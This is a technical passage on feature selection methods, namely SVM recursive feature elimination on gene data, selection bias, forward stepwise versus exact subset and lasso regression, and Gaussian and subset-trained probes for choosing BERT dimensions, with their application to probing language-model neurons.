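A linear support vector machine (SVM) adds up weighted inputs and a constant, as a logistic probe does, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. If a weighted sum can separate the training examples without error, training finds the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. It does this by minimizing a loss, half the sum of the squared weights, while keeping every training example's total at least 1 from zero on the correct side. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the result.

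In each round, RFE trains the SVM on the remaining genes and removes the one with the smallest squared weight. It continues until no genes remain, and the reverse order of removal gives their ranking.

The squared weight serves as an estimate of how much the loss J would rise without the gene. Removing gene i moves its weight from w_i to 0. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in J, with J′ and J″ as the first and second derivatives with respect to that weight:

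change in J ≈ −J′ × w_i + ½ × J″ × w_i²

Training ends at a minimum, where J′ is 0, so only the second term is left. LeCun and colleagues used this estimate in 1990 to prune neural network weights. In least-squares regression on inputs with equal variance, J″ is the same for every input, so ranking by weight works there.

The SVM's loss comes with constraints, so it needs a different argument. Its smallest value equals the largest value of

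Σ α_k − ½ Σ w_j², where w_j = Σ α_k y_k x_kj

Here α_k is a multiplier for training example k, y_k is its class (+1 or −1), and x_kj is the activity of gene j in that example. If we drop gene i and keep the multipliers fixed, the second sum loses w_i² and the expression rises by ½w_i². Guyon and colleagues use this amount as the score. Retraining chooses new multipliers, which can raise the expression further but cannot lower it, so the true rise in loss is at least ½w_i².

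This also lets RFE start with more genes than samples. Zhang objected to backward elimination in that situation because the fit stays perfect whichever input is removed. An SVM's loss still depends on which gene is removed, because the remaining weights must grow to keep the examples apart.

The score is designed for removing one gene at a time, and Guyon and colleagues warn that it becomes a poor guide when many genes are removed at once. They still removed genes in blocks on their larger dataset. They first cut the set from 7,129 genes to 4,096, the nearest power of 2, and then halved it each time, for a total of 14 fits. On the smaller dataset they mostly removed one gene at a time. Single removals gave better results, but the differences were significant only for sets of fewer than 100 genes. They therefore suggested starting with blocks and switching to single removals at a few hundred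 genes. *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection* describes such a schedule, removing genes in blocks until 256 remain and then one at a time.

### Error rates with few genes

The first dataset contained 7,129 gene measurements per sample from leukaemia patients. The task was to distinguish two types of the disease, with 38 samples for choosing genes and training and 34 for testing. The second dataset contained measurements of 2,000 genes in each of 62 colon tissues, 40 cancerous and 22 normal.

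For comparison, Guyon and colleagues used a filter that Golub and colleagues had published in 1999. It scores each gene by the difference between its two class averages, divided by the sum of its two standard deviations, and ranks the genes once. The table gives the number of leukaemia test samples that an SVM misclassified with each set of genes.

| Genes used | Errors out of 34, genes from RFE | Errors out of 34, genes ranked once |
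|---|---|---|
| 7,129 (all) | 5 | 5 |
| 64 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |

RFE did better with 2 to 32 genes, but only by one to three patients. Based on test errors, Guyon and colleagues were 84% confident that the RFE genes were better. Their confidence rose to 99% under a stricter measure, the number of patients a test would have to leave undiagnosed to avoid any error. The choice of genes mattered more than the choice of classifier. Golub's classifier, in which each gene contributes a weighted vote, also made no errors with its best set of RFE genes, though it needed 64.

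On the colon data, with 31 samples for training and 31 for testing, the SVM made 3 errors with 8 genes chosen by RFE, 5 with 8 genes chosen by the filter, and 5 with all 2,000 genes. Guyon and colleagues then pooled the 62 samples to have more data for choosing genes, and reported 98% accuracy with four genes, against 86% for the filter. Ambroise and McLachlan showed that this estimate has a serious flaw.

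### Genes that work as a set

A gene that survives to the end of RFE need not be a good classifier alone. Guyon and colleagues claim only that the surviving genes work well together. In the leukaemia data, RFE and the filter shared at most a quarter of their genes when each selected 16 or fewer. The filter's 16 genes were nearly interchangeable because each correlated strongly with one of the two diseases, while the RFE genes complemented each other.

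Guyon and colleagues tested RFE on an artificial problem in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input alone carries any information about it. Another 50 inputs are pure noise. They used a nonlinear SVM, which can represent this kind of combination. RFE kept the correct pair in 22 of 30 trials with 30 training examples, and in 28 of 30 trials with 40 examples.

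Refitting after each cut is essential. On the colon data, ranking the genes by the weights of a single SVM trained on all of them gave consistently worse small sets. The reason is the same as in example B, where copies of a neuron split their weight in the first fit.

The classifier used in RFE also affects which genes survive. Normal colon samples contain more muscle than tumour samples do, so a muscle gene can separate the two groups even if it has nothing to do with cancer. The first gene described as "smooth muscle" ranked 41st in RFE with an SVM, 5th in the filter's list, and 1st when Guyon and colleagues ran RFE with a least-squares classifier. They suspect that the SVM did better because it relies on borderline samples, which in these data did not follow the usual muscle pattern. They also observed that slightly changing the set of inputs often produced a completely different RFE order.

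Guyon and colleagues checked the top seven colon genes against the medical literature and found a plausible link to the disease for each. One of the seven came from a parasite, *Trypanosoma*. They first suspected an error, then found reports that infected patients develop resistance to colon cancer. Since they found a plausible link even for this gene, the check is weak evidence that the others are relevant to the disease.

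A search over combinations of genes, starting from a set chosen by RFE, easily found a pair that made no errors in cross-validation on the training samples. However, that pair misclassified 13 of the 34 test patients, while the pair chosen by RFE misclassified 4.

### Selection bias

The pooled colon results relied on leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a classifier on all samples but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each sample. Guyon and colleagues had already run RFE on all 62 samples, so the genes were chosen using every test sample. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured the resulting bias in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*.

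Even if none of the 2,000 genes were related to the disease, about 20 would differ between tumour and normal samples at the 1% significance level, and a search over all the samples would find them.

Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the tumour and normal labels of the colon samples 20 times and ran RFE on each shuffled set. No classifier can predict random labels, yet the leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with 8. Error estimates that corrected for the gene selection were 40% to 45%, roughly the same as guessing.

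With the real labels, they split the colon data in half 50 times, chose genes on one half and tested on the other. The average test error was at least 17.5% for every number of genes. When they used all 62 samples, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 10 to 15 percentage points. For leukaemia, where the classes are easier to separate, it was too low by 2 to 3 points.

Forward selection had the same problem. Ambroise and McLachlan used Fisher's linear discriminant, another weighted-sum classifier, and first narrowed each dataset to 400 genes to save time. The search then added genes according to the leave-one-out error. With three genes, that error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. The corrected errors were about 15% and 5%, and the colon search needed more than seven genes to reach its corrected error.

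The remedy is to treat selection as part of training and repeat it inside each fold of the cross-validation:

1. Divide the samples into ten parts.
2. Set one part aside, and run the whole selection on the other nine, starting from the full list of genes.
3. Train the classifier on the chosen genes and count its errors on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts and average the ten error rates.

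Ambroise and McLachlan preferred ten-fold cross-validation to leaving out one sample at a time, because leave-one-out error estimates varied too much. They also recommended a bootstrap version, which repeats the selection on random resamples of the data and tests on the samples that each resample omits. The genes selected will usually differ between folds, and at most a few will match those selected from all the data. The averaged error therefore measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than that of any particular set of genes.

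After correction, pruning still beat forward selection by 2 or 3 percentage points on both datasets. The difference seems to come from the search, since forward selection with an SVM did about as well as forward selection with Fisher's discriminant. But pruning did not make the SVM noticeably more accurate than using all the genes. The corrected error stayed flat down to about 64 genes and rose sharply below that, so the benefit of pruning was a much shorter list of genes at the same accuracy.

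The leukaemia table above avoids the main bias, because Guyon and colleagues chose the genes without using the test patients. Quoting the 8-gene or 16-gene result as RFE's accuracy would introduce a milder bias, because we picked those sizes by looking at the test errors. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes this second kind of leakage, in which the validation samples decide which gene set counts as best. Avoiding it requires either another set of samples or a rule that fixes the size in advance.

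Ambroise and McLachlan list six colon tissues whose labels are in doubt, including all three that Guyon and colleagues reported as test errors for their 8-gene set. When the six were removed, the estimated selection bias almost vanished. Ambroise and McLachlan consider this unsurprising, since a dataset without its difficult cases is easy to classify with almost any genes.

### How correlated inputs distort the ranking

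Genes' expression levels are often correlated, which shrinks their weights, as it did for the copied neurons in example B. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) derives a formula for the effect of correlation on importance scores in random forests, which average many decision trees. An input's score is how much the error rises when that input's values are shuffled. If the inputs and target are jointly normal and each input has a variance of 1, this score is twice the squared weight in a linear regression, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as the RFE score.

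Take p inputs that each have a covariance of τ with the target and a correlation of c with one another. Each gets the weight

w = τ / (1 − c + pc)

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.9, a single input has a weight of 0.7, two inputs have weights of 0.37 each, and ten have 0.08 each. A large group of useful, correlated genes can therefore rank below one mediocre gene that is uncorrelated with the others.

Gregorutti and colleagues illustrate the effect with two such inputs, four independent inputs with a covariance of 0.6, and some irrelevant ones. The first fit ranks the correlated pair fifth and sixth. Pruning one input at a time removes the irrelevant inputs and then one of the pair, after which the other's weight rises from 0.37 to 0.7 and it ranks first. Cutting from six inputs to three in one step would remove both. *Identification of Prognostic Biomarker Candidates Associated With Melanoma Using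 High-Dimensional Genomic Data* describes a variant of RFE that restores a representative input when a cut has removed an entire correlated group. *Comparison of five supervised feature selection algorithms* credits this variant to Yan and colleagues, who found that it outperformed plain RFE.

In simulations, recomputing the ranking after each removal produces smaller sets of inputs. In one of the classification problems that Gregorutti and colleagues simulated, random forests with two inputs had an error of 4% when RFE chose the inputs and 23% when a fixed initial ranking did. They acknowledge that the fixed ranking did better in one earlier comparison on real data.

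RFE can reach a low error while discarding original inputs and keeping noisy replicas of them. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) reports a simulation in which some inputs had such replicas. RFE reached its lowest error with five inputs, while a fixed ranking needed about twelve. RFE eliminated two of the original inputs early and kept their replicas more often, even though the originals correlated more strongly with the target, but this did not make its predictions worse.

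A better score for each removal would not solve this. *MMD-based Variable Importance for Distributional Random Forest* (2023) scores an input by the information lost when it is removed, so every member of a highly correlated group ranks low until only one is left. Small differences between the members therefore still decide which one is kept.

### What carries over to neurons

The pruning loop works for probes with little change, but the score needs more care. For a logistic probe, J″ is the average of p(1 − p)a² over the examples, where a is the neuron's activation and p is the predicted probability. J″ differs between neurons, largely because their activations differ in scale. Guyon and colleagues standardised every gene before training, and standardising activations in the same way removes the differences due to scale.

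Layers have about as many neurons as these datasets have genes, but the gene studies had only dozens of examples, while a researcher with a labelled corpus can often collect thousands of activations. Among 2,000 unrelated genes measured in 62 samples, the strongest chance correlation with the label is typically a little over 0.4. Among 16,384 unrelated neurons, the width of a Pythia-6.9B layer, measured on 10,000 independent examples, it is about 0.04. Selection bias should therefore be much smaller for neurons, except when a feature is so rare that only a few dozen positive examples exist. With plenty of examples, a researcher can also set aside a separate test set, which Ambroise and McLachlan thought impractical for tissue samples. The test set still has to be kept out of every selection step, including any filter used before the first fit.

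More examples make the fits slower, however. Guyon and colleagues' SVM solver uses a table of scalar products between pairs of training examples. For 62 samples the table has 3,844 entries, and after each removal the solver only subtracts the removed gene's contribution. Ranking all 2,000 colon genes took about 15 minutes on a Pentium processor. For 10,000 passages the table would have 100 million entries, so it makes more sense to fit the weights directly, with an amount of computation that depends on the number of neurons.

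Gene selection and probing also differ in whether redundant inputs should be discarded. Discarding redundant genes makes a diagnostic test cheaper because there are fewer genes to measure, but someone who wants to know which neurons respond to French needs the redundant neurons too.

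## Forward selection against exact search in simulated regression

Das and Kempe's theorem limits how far forward selection can fall behind the best set on the training data. It takes experiments to find out how far it usually falls behind and whether the gap matters on new examples. For decades statisticians could run these experiments only on small problems, because the standard software for exact selection in regression handled at most about 30 inputs.

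### Exact selection with an integer solver

Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, raised that limit by passing the problem to commercial optimisation software. They gave each of the p inputs a switch z that is either 0 or 1, and minimised the squared error under two constraints:

−M × zᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ M × zᵢ for every input i

z₁ + z₂ + … + z_p ≤ k

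M is a number at least as large as any weight in the best solution. An input whose switch is 0 must have a weight of 0, so at most k inputs can enter the regression.

The solver keeps the best set it has found so far and also solves an easier problem in which switches may take values between 0 and 1. No real set can have a lower loss than the minimum of this easier problem, so that minimum is a lower bound. Fixing switches at 0 or 1 raises the bound, and when the bound meets the loss of the best set, that set is optimal. If a researcher stops the solver early, the remaining gap is the most by which the set's loss could exceed the optimum. On a diabetes dataset with 64 inputs, the solver found the best set in a small fraction of the running time and spent the rest proving that it was optimal.

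Bertsimas and colleagues could prove within minutes that a subset was optimal for problems with hundreds of inputs and thousands of examples. They also claimed that exact selection predicts better. In simulations with 500 examples and 100 inputs, 10 of them relevant, exact selection generally had the lowest prediction error and stepwise regression the highest. They conceded only that the lasso did marginally better in some simulations with weak signals and far more inputs than examples.

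### The design of the larger comparison

These results surprised Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), who repeated and extended the simulations in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*. They compared four methods:

- Exact selection, with the solver of Bertsimas and colleagues.
- Forward selection, scored by the squared error.
- The lasso, the regression version of the penalised probe, which shrinks every weight towards zero.
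- The relaxed lasso, which takes the inputs that the lasso selects and averages their lasso weights with their ordinary least-squares weights, in a proportion that the researcher tunes.

In each simulation, y was a weighted sum of a few relevant inputs plus noise. The inputs were normally distributed, and the correlation between inputs i and j was ρ^|i−j|, with ρ equal to 0, 0.35 or 0.7. The simulations covered four problem sizes and four patterns of true weights. In one pattern, the relevant inputs all had a weight of 1, and in another their weights fell from 10 to 0.5.

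The most important variable was the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise. It caps the share of variance that any method can explain:

highest possible R² = SNR / (1 + SNR)

Bertsimas and colleagues used signal-to-noise ratios from about 2 to 10, which allow an R² of 0.67 to 0.91. Hastie and colleagues thought these values unrealistic. In their experience, an R² of 0.5 is rare for noisy observational data and 0.2 is more typical, so they used ten ratios from 0.05 to 6.

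Hastie and colleagues chose each method's settings, such as the number of inputs, by its error on a separate validation set. They then measured how well the fitted regression would predict new data. One measure was the error in predicting the noise-free part of y, divided by the error from always predicting zero. Another was the total test error divided by the noise variance, a ratio that cannot fall below 1. They also recorded R² and the number of non-zero weights, and averaged everything over ten repetitions.

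The solver was limited to three minutes per set size, but a single combination of problem size and weight pattern could still take up to 750 hours. The table shows the average time to compute a full range of solutions. For exact and forward selection, that range is every set size up to 50, or up to 10 in the smallest problem.

| Examples | Inputs | Relevant inputs | Exact selection | Forward selection | Lasso |
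|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 3.4 seconds | 0.006 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | about 120 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | about 126 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 0.011 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | about 144 minutes | 0.28 seconds | 0.019 seconds |

With 100 inputs, the solver proved an average of 17.55 of its 50 solutions optimal. With 1,000 inputs, it proved an average of 1.61, including the trivial set of size 1. Mazumder told Hastie and colleagues that the solver often finds the best set within three minutes at 100 inputs, but that three minutes may be too short at 1,000. The results for 1,000 inputs may therefore come from a solver that stopped before finding the best sets.

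### Which method predicted best

Forward selection and exact selection predicted about equally well throughout, although forward selection was thousands of times faster on the larger problems.

The lasso did better than both forward selection and exact search when the signal was weak and worse when it was strong. With a correlation of 0.35 and five relevant inputs of equal weight, the test-error curves crossed at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about 1.22 for 10 inputs and about 0.42 for 100 inputs, where the highest possible R² is 0.55 and 0.30, respectively. Higher correlation usually moved the crossing to a higher SNR. With 1,000 inputs, the curves often did not cross, even at an SNR of 6.

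In nearly every case, the relaxed lasso matched or beat the best of the other three methods. Hastie and colleagues noted that the differences in R² were small in absolute terms, and concluded that it makes sense to favour methods that are easy to compute.

### Why a better search can predict worse

Exact selection always has the lowest training error for a given number of inputs, but some of that advantage comes from fitting noise. Suppose that 100 uncorrelated inputs have no relation to y, and that the noise has variance σ². On average, a regression on one input chosen in advance reduces the total squared training error by σ², and a regression on the best of the 100 reduces it by between 7σ² and 8σ². On n training examples, the regression on the best input also adds between 7σ²/n and 8σ²/n to the expected error on new data, about as much as a regression on seven or eight inputs chosen in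 advance.

Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely a method's predictions follow the noise in its training data. A regression on k fixed inputs has k effective degrees of freedom. Hastie and colleagues found that, on a problem with 30 inputs, forward and exact selection of k inputs both had more than k, while the lasso's value equalled the average number of inputs it selected. The lasso also searches for inputs, but its shrinkage cancels the extra overfitting from the search.

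Shrinkage helps because estimated weights are noisy. If a weight has a true value of w and its estimate has a variance of v, multiplying the estimate by c gives an expected squared error of

(1 − c)² × w² + c² × v

When w² equals v, halving the estimate (c = 0.5) halves the error. When w² is much larger than v, the best c is close to 1, so strong shrinkage increases the error. This is why the lasso compares poorly when the signal is strong. To avoid shrinking the useful weights too much, it needs a smaller penalty, which includes many irrelevant inputs. The relaxed lasso can undo the shrinkage without adding inputs.

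To choose 5 of 100 inputs, forward selection compares 490 sets, while exact selection chooses among about 75 million. This wider choice could have made exact selection overfit more, but in these simulations its predictions stayed close to those of forward selection.

### The stopping rule and the published replies

Stepwise regression had done badly in the earlier study because Bertsimas and colleagues chose the number of inputs with AIC, a formula that adds a fixed penalty for each input, instead of with validation data. Mazumder explained this to Hastie and colleagues. In the example above, AIC accepts any input that reduces the squared error by more than about 2σ². The best of 100 useless inputs reduces it by 7σ² or 8σ², so AIC accepts it. George agreed in a published comment that the large gap between stepwise and exact selection disappears once both use validation data.

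Hastie and colleagues qualified their main finding in the published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso?* (2020). Forward and exact selection still performed similarly in a large proportion of settings, but exact selection did better in some cases with a strong signal.

The journal published that version with a companion paper, *Sparse regression* (2019), by Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, which favours exact methods. In their rejoinder to the comments, they accepted that much of the lasso's practical success comes from its protection against noise, and that the pursuit of sparsity should not overshadow this protection. Their own exact method includes a ridge penalty for this reason.

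### Improving a set by swaps

A researcher can also start from a quick approximate solution and try to improve it. In *Fast Best Subset Selection*, Hazimeh and Mazumder (2018) start with coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and sets it to zero if the input doesn't reduce the error enough to outweigh a fixed penalty. They then use swaps, which replace one input in the set with another.

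1. Remove one input from the set and keep the other weights fixed.
2. For each input outside the set, compute the weight it would get in the empty place.
3. If the largest of these weights exceeds the removed one in absolute value, make the swap and run coordinate descent again.
4. Otherwise restore the input and try removing another. Stop when no removal leads to a swap.

Comparing weights is enough because the inputs are on a common scale. With the other weights fixed, removing an input raises the squared error by the square of its weight, and adding an input lowers it by the square of the new weight.

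In example A, the swap search makes the same exchange as Ament and Gomes's method. Forward selection picks x₃ and x₁. On a common scale, x₃ has a weight of 0.87 in this pair, but x₂ would have a weight of 1 in its place, so the search replaces x₃ with x₂.

With s of p inputs selected, a complete check covers s × (p − s) swaps. Hazimeh and Mazumder reuse correlations already in memory, so checking each swap takes only a few arithmetic operations, and the search can handle a million inputs. The search typically ends within 20 rounds, and every round but the last makes one swap that lowers the loss.

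In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 20 of them relevant, and an SNR of 5, adding swaps to coordinate descent made little difference when neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.5, but improved the results substantially when the correlation was 0.9. At the higher correlation, coordinate descent with swaps recovered exactly the right inputs in every trial once it had about 900 examples, whereas forward selection did so in only about 30% of trials with 1,000 examples. The simulations didn't measure how often a swap would improve a set chosen by forward selection, though its low recovery rate suggests there was often room for improvement.

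Swapping up to two or five inputs at a time reduced the loss further in a harder problem, but most of the gain came from single swaps.

### Prediction and recovery

Hastie and colleagues measured prediction, and warned that measuring how well each method finds the relevant inputs might give different results. Hazimeh and Mazumder measured both. In one experiment they simulated 1,000 examples with 50,000 inputs, 100 of them relevant, and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. The prediction error in the table is the squared error in predicting the noise-free part of y, as a share of that part's total size.

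| Method | Inputs selected | Relevant inputs found | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 216 | 64 | 8.9% |
| Lasso | 808 | 95 | 7.9% |
| Relaxed lasso | 602 | 95 | 7.9% |
| Coordinate descent with swaps | 160 | 79 | 5% |
| Coordinate descent with a ridge penalty, no swaps | 100 | 100 | 1% |

Forward selection and the lasso predicted almost equally well but selected very different inputs. The lasso found nearly all the relevant inputs, but only 12% of the inputs it selected were relevant, compared with 30% for forward selection. The relaxed lasso, the best predictor in the study by Hastie and colleagues, selected about 500 irrelevant inputs in this simulation. Adding a ridge penalty helped more than adding swaps. Hazimeh and Mazumder attribute this to the penalty making good solutions easier to find.

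Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys found the same weakness in their simulations, where at least 80% of the inputs that lasso-based methods selected were irrelevant. They left out stepwise methods, so their results don't show how forward selection compares. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) notes that the lasso was also the least sparse method in the simulations by Hastie and colleagues.

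### Probes on thousands of correlated neurons

A probe for French predicts a yes-or-no label, which has no signal-to-noise ratio in the sense used here, so crossing points such as 0.42 don't apply. The general pattern probably still holds, with shrinkage mattering less when a few neurons predict the feature almost perfectly. When the layer barely encodes the feature, a penalised probe on more neurons may well predict better.

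Researchers usually have more examples for a probe than these simulations or the gene studies had, so searching for the best inputs overfits less. A lower training loss is therefore a better guide to held-out performance for probes, unless the feature is rare.

Correlation is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to neurons. Hastie and colleagues found that forward and exact selection performed similarly when correlations between predictors were at most 0.7 and decreased with their distance in the ordering. Neurons in a layer have no such order, and a neuron can correlate strongly with many others. Hazimeh and Mazumder's results at a correlation of 0.9 suggest that forward selection could choose the wrong neurons much more often when correlations are this strong.

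Exact search is possible for classifiers too. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys report that their method handles logistic regression with tens of thousands of inputs, enough for a layer of Pythia-6.9B. But at three minutes per search, 100 features in each of the model's 32 layers would take 160 hours for a single value of k.

Swaps would also take more computation for a logistic probe, because Hazimeh and Mazumder's shortcut relies on squared error. Checking every one-for-one swap for a set of 8 neurons out of 16,384 would take 131,008 fits, almost exactly as many as forward selection needs to build the set.

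Recovery is harder to judge in a real layer than in a simulation because the true neurons are unknown. There may not even be a true set, since the label need not depend on a weighted sum of a few activations. Hastie and colleagues say an advantage of measuring prediction is that it remains meaningful when the true relationship is not linear.

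## Forward selection of BERT dimensions with a probe trained once

Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions by forward selection takes 37,175 fits if each candidate set needs its own probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by fitting one probe on all 768 dimensions. A probe for any smaller set can be derived from it, so the search can score candidates without further training. Stańczak and colleagues later trained one set of weights on many random sets of dimensions and used it to score every candidate. Both groups searched multilingual BERT, which was trained on many languages, for the dimensions that carry grammatical properties of words, such as tense, number and case.

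### One Gaussian for each class

A logistic probe models the label directly. The Gaussian probe models the activations of each class and then works out which class fits a given word best. For a class v, such as past tense, it needs the average activation vector μ_v, the covariance matrix S_v, and p(v), the share of words in that class. The covariance matrix is a 768-by-768 table with each dimension's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The log density of an activation vector a with d dimensions is

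log p(a | v) = −½ × [(a − μ_v)ᵀ S_v⁻¹ (a − μ_v) + log det S_v + d log 2π]

The first term is the squared distance between a and the class average, in units that allow for spread and correlation. Bayes' rule turns the densities into probabilities:

P(v | a) = p(v) × p(a | v) / [sum of p(u) × p(a | u) over all classes u]

If a list of numbers follows a multivariate normal distribution, any part of the list does too, with the same means, variances and covariances. To get the probe for a set C, we keep the entries of μ_v that belong to C and the matching rows and columns of S_v:

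p(a_C | v) = normal density with mean μ_v[C] and covariance S_v[C, C]

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such a probe decomposable. Fitting a Gaussian to C alone would give the same numbers, apart from a scaling factor that comes from the prior described below. Logistic regression lacks this property, and so does the regression in example B, where the weights on the remaining copies had to rise each time pruning dropped a copy.

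Take two dimensions and two equally common classes, present and past. In both classes, each dimension has a variance of 1 and the covariance between them is 0.8. The averages are

μ(present) = (0, 0)

μ(past) = (1, 0)

Dimension 1 is normally distributed around 0 for present-tense words and around 1 for past-tense words, and a probe on it alone classifies 69% of words correctly. Dimension 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe on it alone does no better than chance. A probe on both dimensions is right 80% of the time. Dimension 2 helps because it rises and falls with dimension 1, so it can be used to estimate how much of dimension 1's value is unrelated to tense. For a word with activations (1, 1), dimension 1 alone gives a 62% probability of past tense. The two dimensions together give 30%, because when dimension 2 is high, dimension 1 is likely to be high in the present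 tense too. All three probes are computed from the same averages and covariance matrix.

When each class has its own covariance matrix, as in the real probe, the boundary between classes is curved instead of straight. A dimension can then help even if its average is the same in both classes, as long as its spread differs.

For BERT, the probe estimates 296,064 numbers per class, made up of 768 averages and 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. Some classes have fewer words than BERT has dimensions, so their covariance matrices would have no inverse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a Bayesian prior that pulls each estimate towards a matrix whose covariances are all zero.

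Getting the probe for a new set of dimensions takes almost no time, but scoring it still requires inverting a matrix with up to 50 rows and computing the density of every validation word. This is fast enough that all the paper's experiments, on 36 languages and two kinds of word vector, took less than three days on one graphics card.

### The search and its scores

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used labelled words from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations. For each property in each language, they fitted one Gaussian per class on the training split. They then ran forward selection, scoring each candidate set of dimensions by the log-likelihood of the validation labels, and evaluated the chosen sets on the test split. They continued the search to 50 dimensions even when the score fell, because a dimension with a few outliers can improve accuracy while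 lowering the log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

They rely less on accuracy for the final evaluation because it can mislead. For Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65%, but so did always guessing the most common value. Their preferred measure is mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that the activations remove. It equals the entropy of the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected loss, in bits, cannot be smaller than that remaining uncertainty, so the test loss gives an estimated lower bound:

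mutual information ≥ label entropy − average test loss

Dividing by the label entropy makes scores comparable across properties. If half the words are past tense, the entropy is 1 bit. A loss of 0.4 bits then gives a score of 0.6, and a loss of 1.3 bits gives −0.3, which is worse than guessing from the class proportions.

True mutual information cannot fall when a set gains a dimension, but the estimate can, because the probe overfits or the Gaussian fits the new dimension badly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore give each set the best score that any of its subsets achieves. In a forward search, this means carrying the best score so far forward to each larger set. If a probe scores 0.42 with 30 dimensions and 0.38 with 40, the lower-bound score at 40 is still 0.42. They treat accuracy the same way. The curves therefore never fall, and the probe may be getting worse where a curve is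 flat.

### About 35 dimensions for BERT and 10 for fastText

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word the same 300 numbers in every sentence. Averaged over all languages and properties, two fastText dimensions reached a normalised mutual information of 0.306, about twice the figure for two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap was only 0.053. They concluded that a property takes roughly 10 dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT, with diminishing returns after that.

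The pattern had exceptions. With 50 dimensions, BERT encoded gender, number and animacy better than fastText did, and in Indic languages BERT was already better with two dimensions. In English, two BERT dimensions were enough to separate most present-tense words from past-tense words.

Accuracy hardly improved between 50 dimensions and the full vector, but this is weak evidence that 50 dimensions hold nearly all the information, because the Gaussian probe performs poorly on the full vector. When Stańczak and colleagues tested it on 29 combinations of language and property in multilingual BERT, it averaged 87% accuracy on all 768 dimensions, while an ordinary linear probe averaged 95%. The figure of 35 is therefore the number of dimensions at which this probe stops improving much, and BERT may hold further information that the probe cannot use.

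Some dimensions outside the chosen set are also informative. In the same tests, the Gaussian probe averaged 80% accuracy on random sets of 50 dimensions.

### Activations that are not Gaussian

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the activations are unlikely to follow a Gaussian distribution. They show that two fastText dimensions together indicate whether a Portuguese word is singular or plural, but their joint distribution is far from Gaussian. The Gaussian search did not favour this pair. They found it using a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, the latter having much heavier tails. A search guided by a Gaussian probe can therefore miss informative dimensions because of the shape of their distribution.

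The misfit also affects the scores. For grammatical case in five randomly chosen languages, the estimated mutual information rose at first and then declined as the search added dimensions. The lower-bound score does not show this decline, but using it does not correct the misfit.

### One set of weights for every subset

Stańczak and colleagues make no assumption about how the activations are distributed. They use a linear probe and handle smaller sets by replacing every dimension outside the set with 0. The set C is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

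P(v | a) = sum over all sets C of p(C) × P(v | a, with dimensions outside C set to 0)

With 2⁷⁶⁸ possible sets, nobody can compute this sum, so training uses random samples and maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

1. Draw five sets from a sampling distribution.
2. For each set, zero the other dimensions and compute the probe's loss.
3. Adjust the probe's weights to reduce the average loss, and adjust the sampling distribution to make sets with a low loss more likely. An entropy term discourages the distribution from settling on one set.
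4. Repeat for up to 2,000 passes through the data, stopping early if the loss on a held-out tenth of the training data no longer improves.

Forward selection then runs with the weights fixed.

Stańczak and colleagues tried two sampling distributions. Poisson sampling flips a separate weighted coin for each dimension. If all the coins were fair, the sets would average 384 dimensions with a standard deviation of 14, so the probe would almost never train on a set of 50. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a set of that size. About one set in fifteen has 50 dimensions or fewer, which probably explains why this version does better on small sets. They still recommend the Poisson version for large experiments because it needs less computation.

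### Comparison with the Gaussian probe

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes separately from the search by testing them on 100 random sets of dimensions at each size. The table gives the normalised mutual information, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over the 29 combinations of language and property. The last row is Dalvi and colleagues' earlier linear probe, which is trained on all dimensions, with some zeroed only during evaluation.

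| Probe | 10 dimensions | 50 dimensions | 250 dimensions | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 (66%) | 0.18 (73%) | 0.54 (86%) | 0.71 (93%) |
| Poisson | −0.18 (62%) | 0.03 (70%) | 0.53 (86%) | 0.71 (94%) |
| Gaussian | −0.15 (69%) | −1.20 (80%) | −61.70 (88%) | −1,067 (87%) |
| Linear, trained on all dimensions | −0.28 (51%) | −0.18 (59%) | 0.24 (77%) | 0.78 (95%) |

The Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy up to 250 dimensions, but from 50 dimensions up its mutual information is by far the lowest, because it is extremely confident when it is wrong. A few very bad cases dominate its averages. With 50 dimensions, it still has higher mutual information than the conditional Poisson probe in 42% of comparisons.

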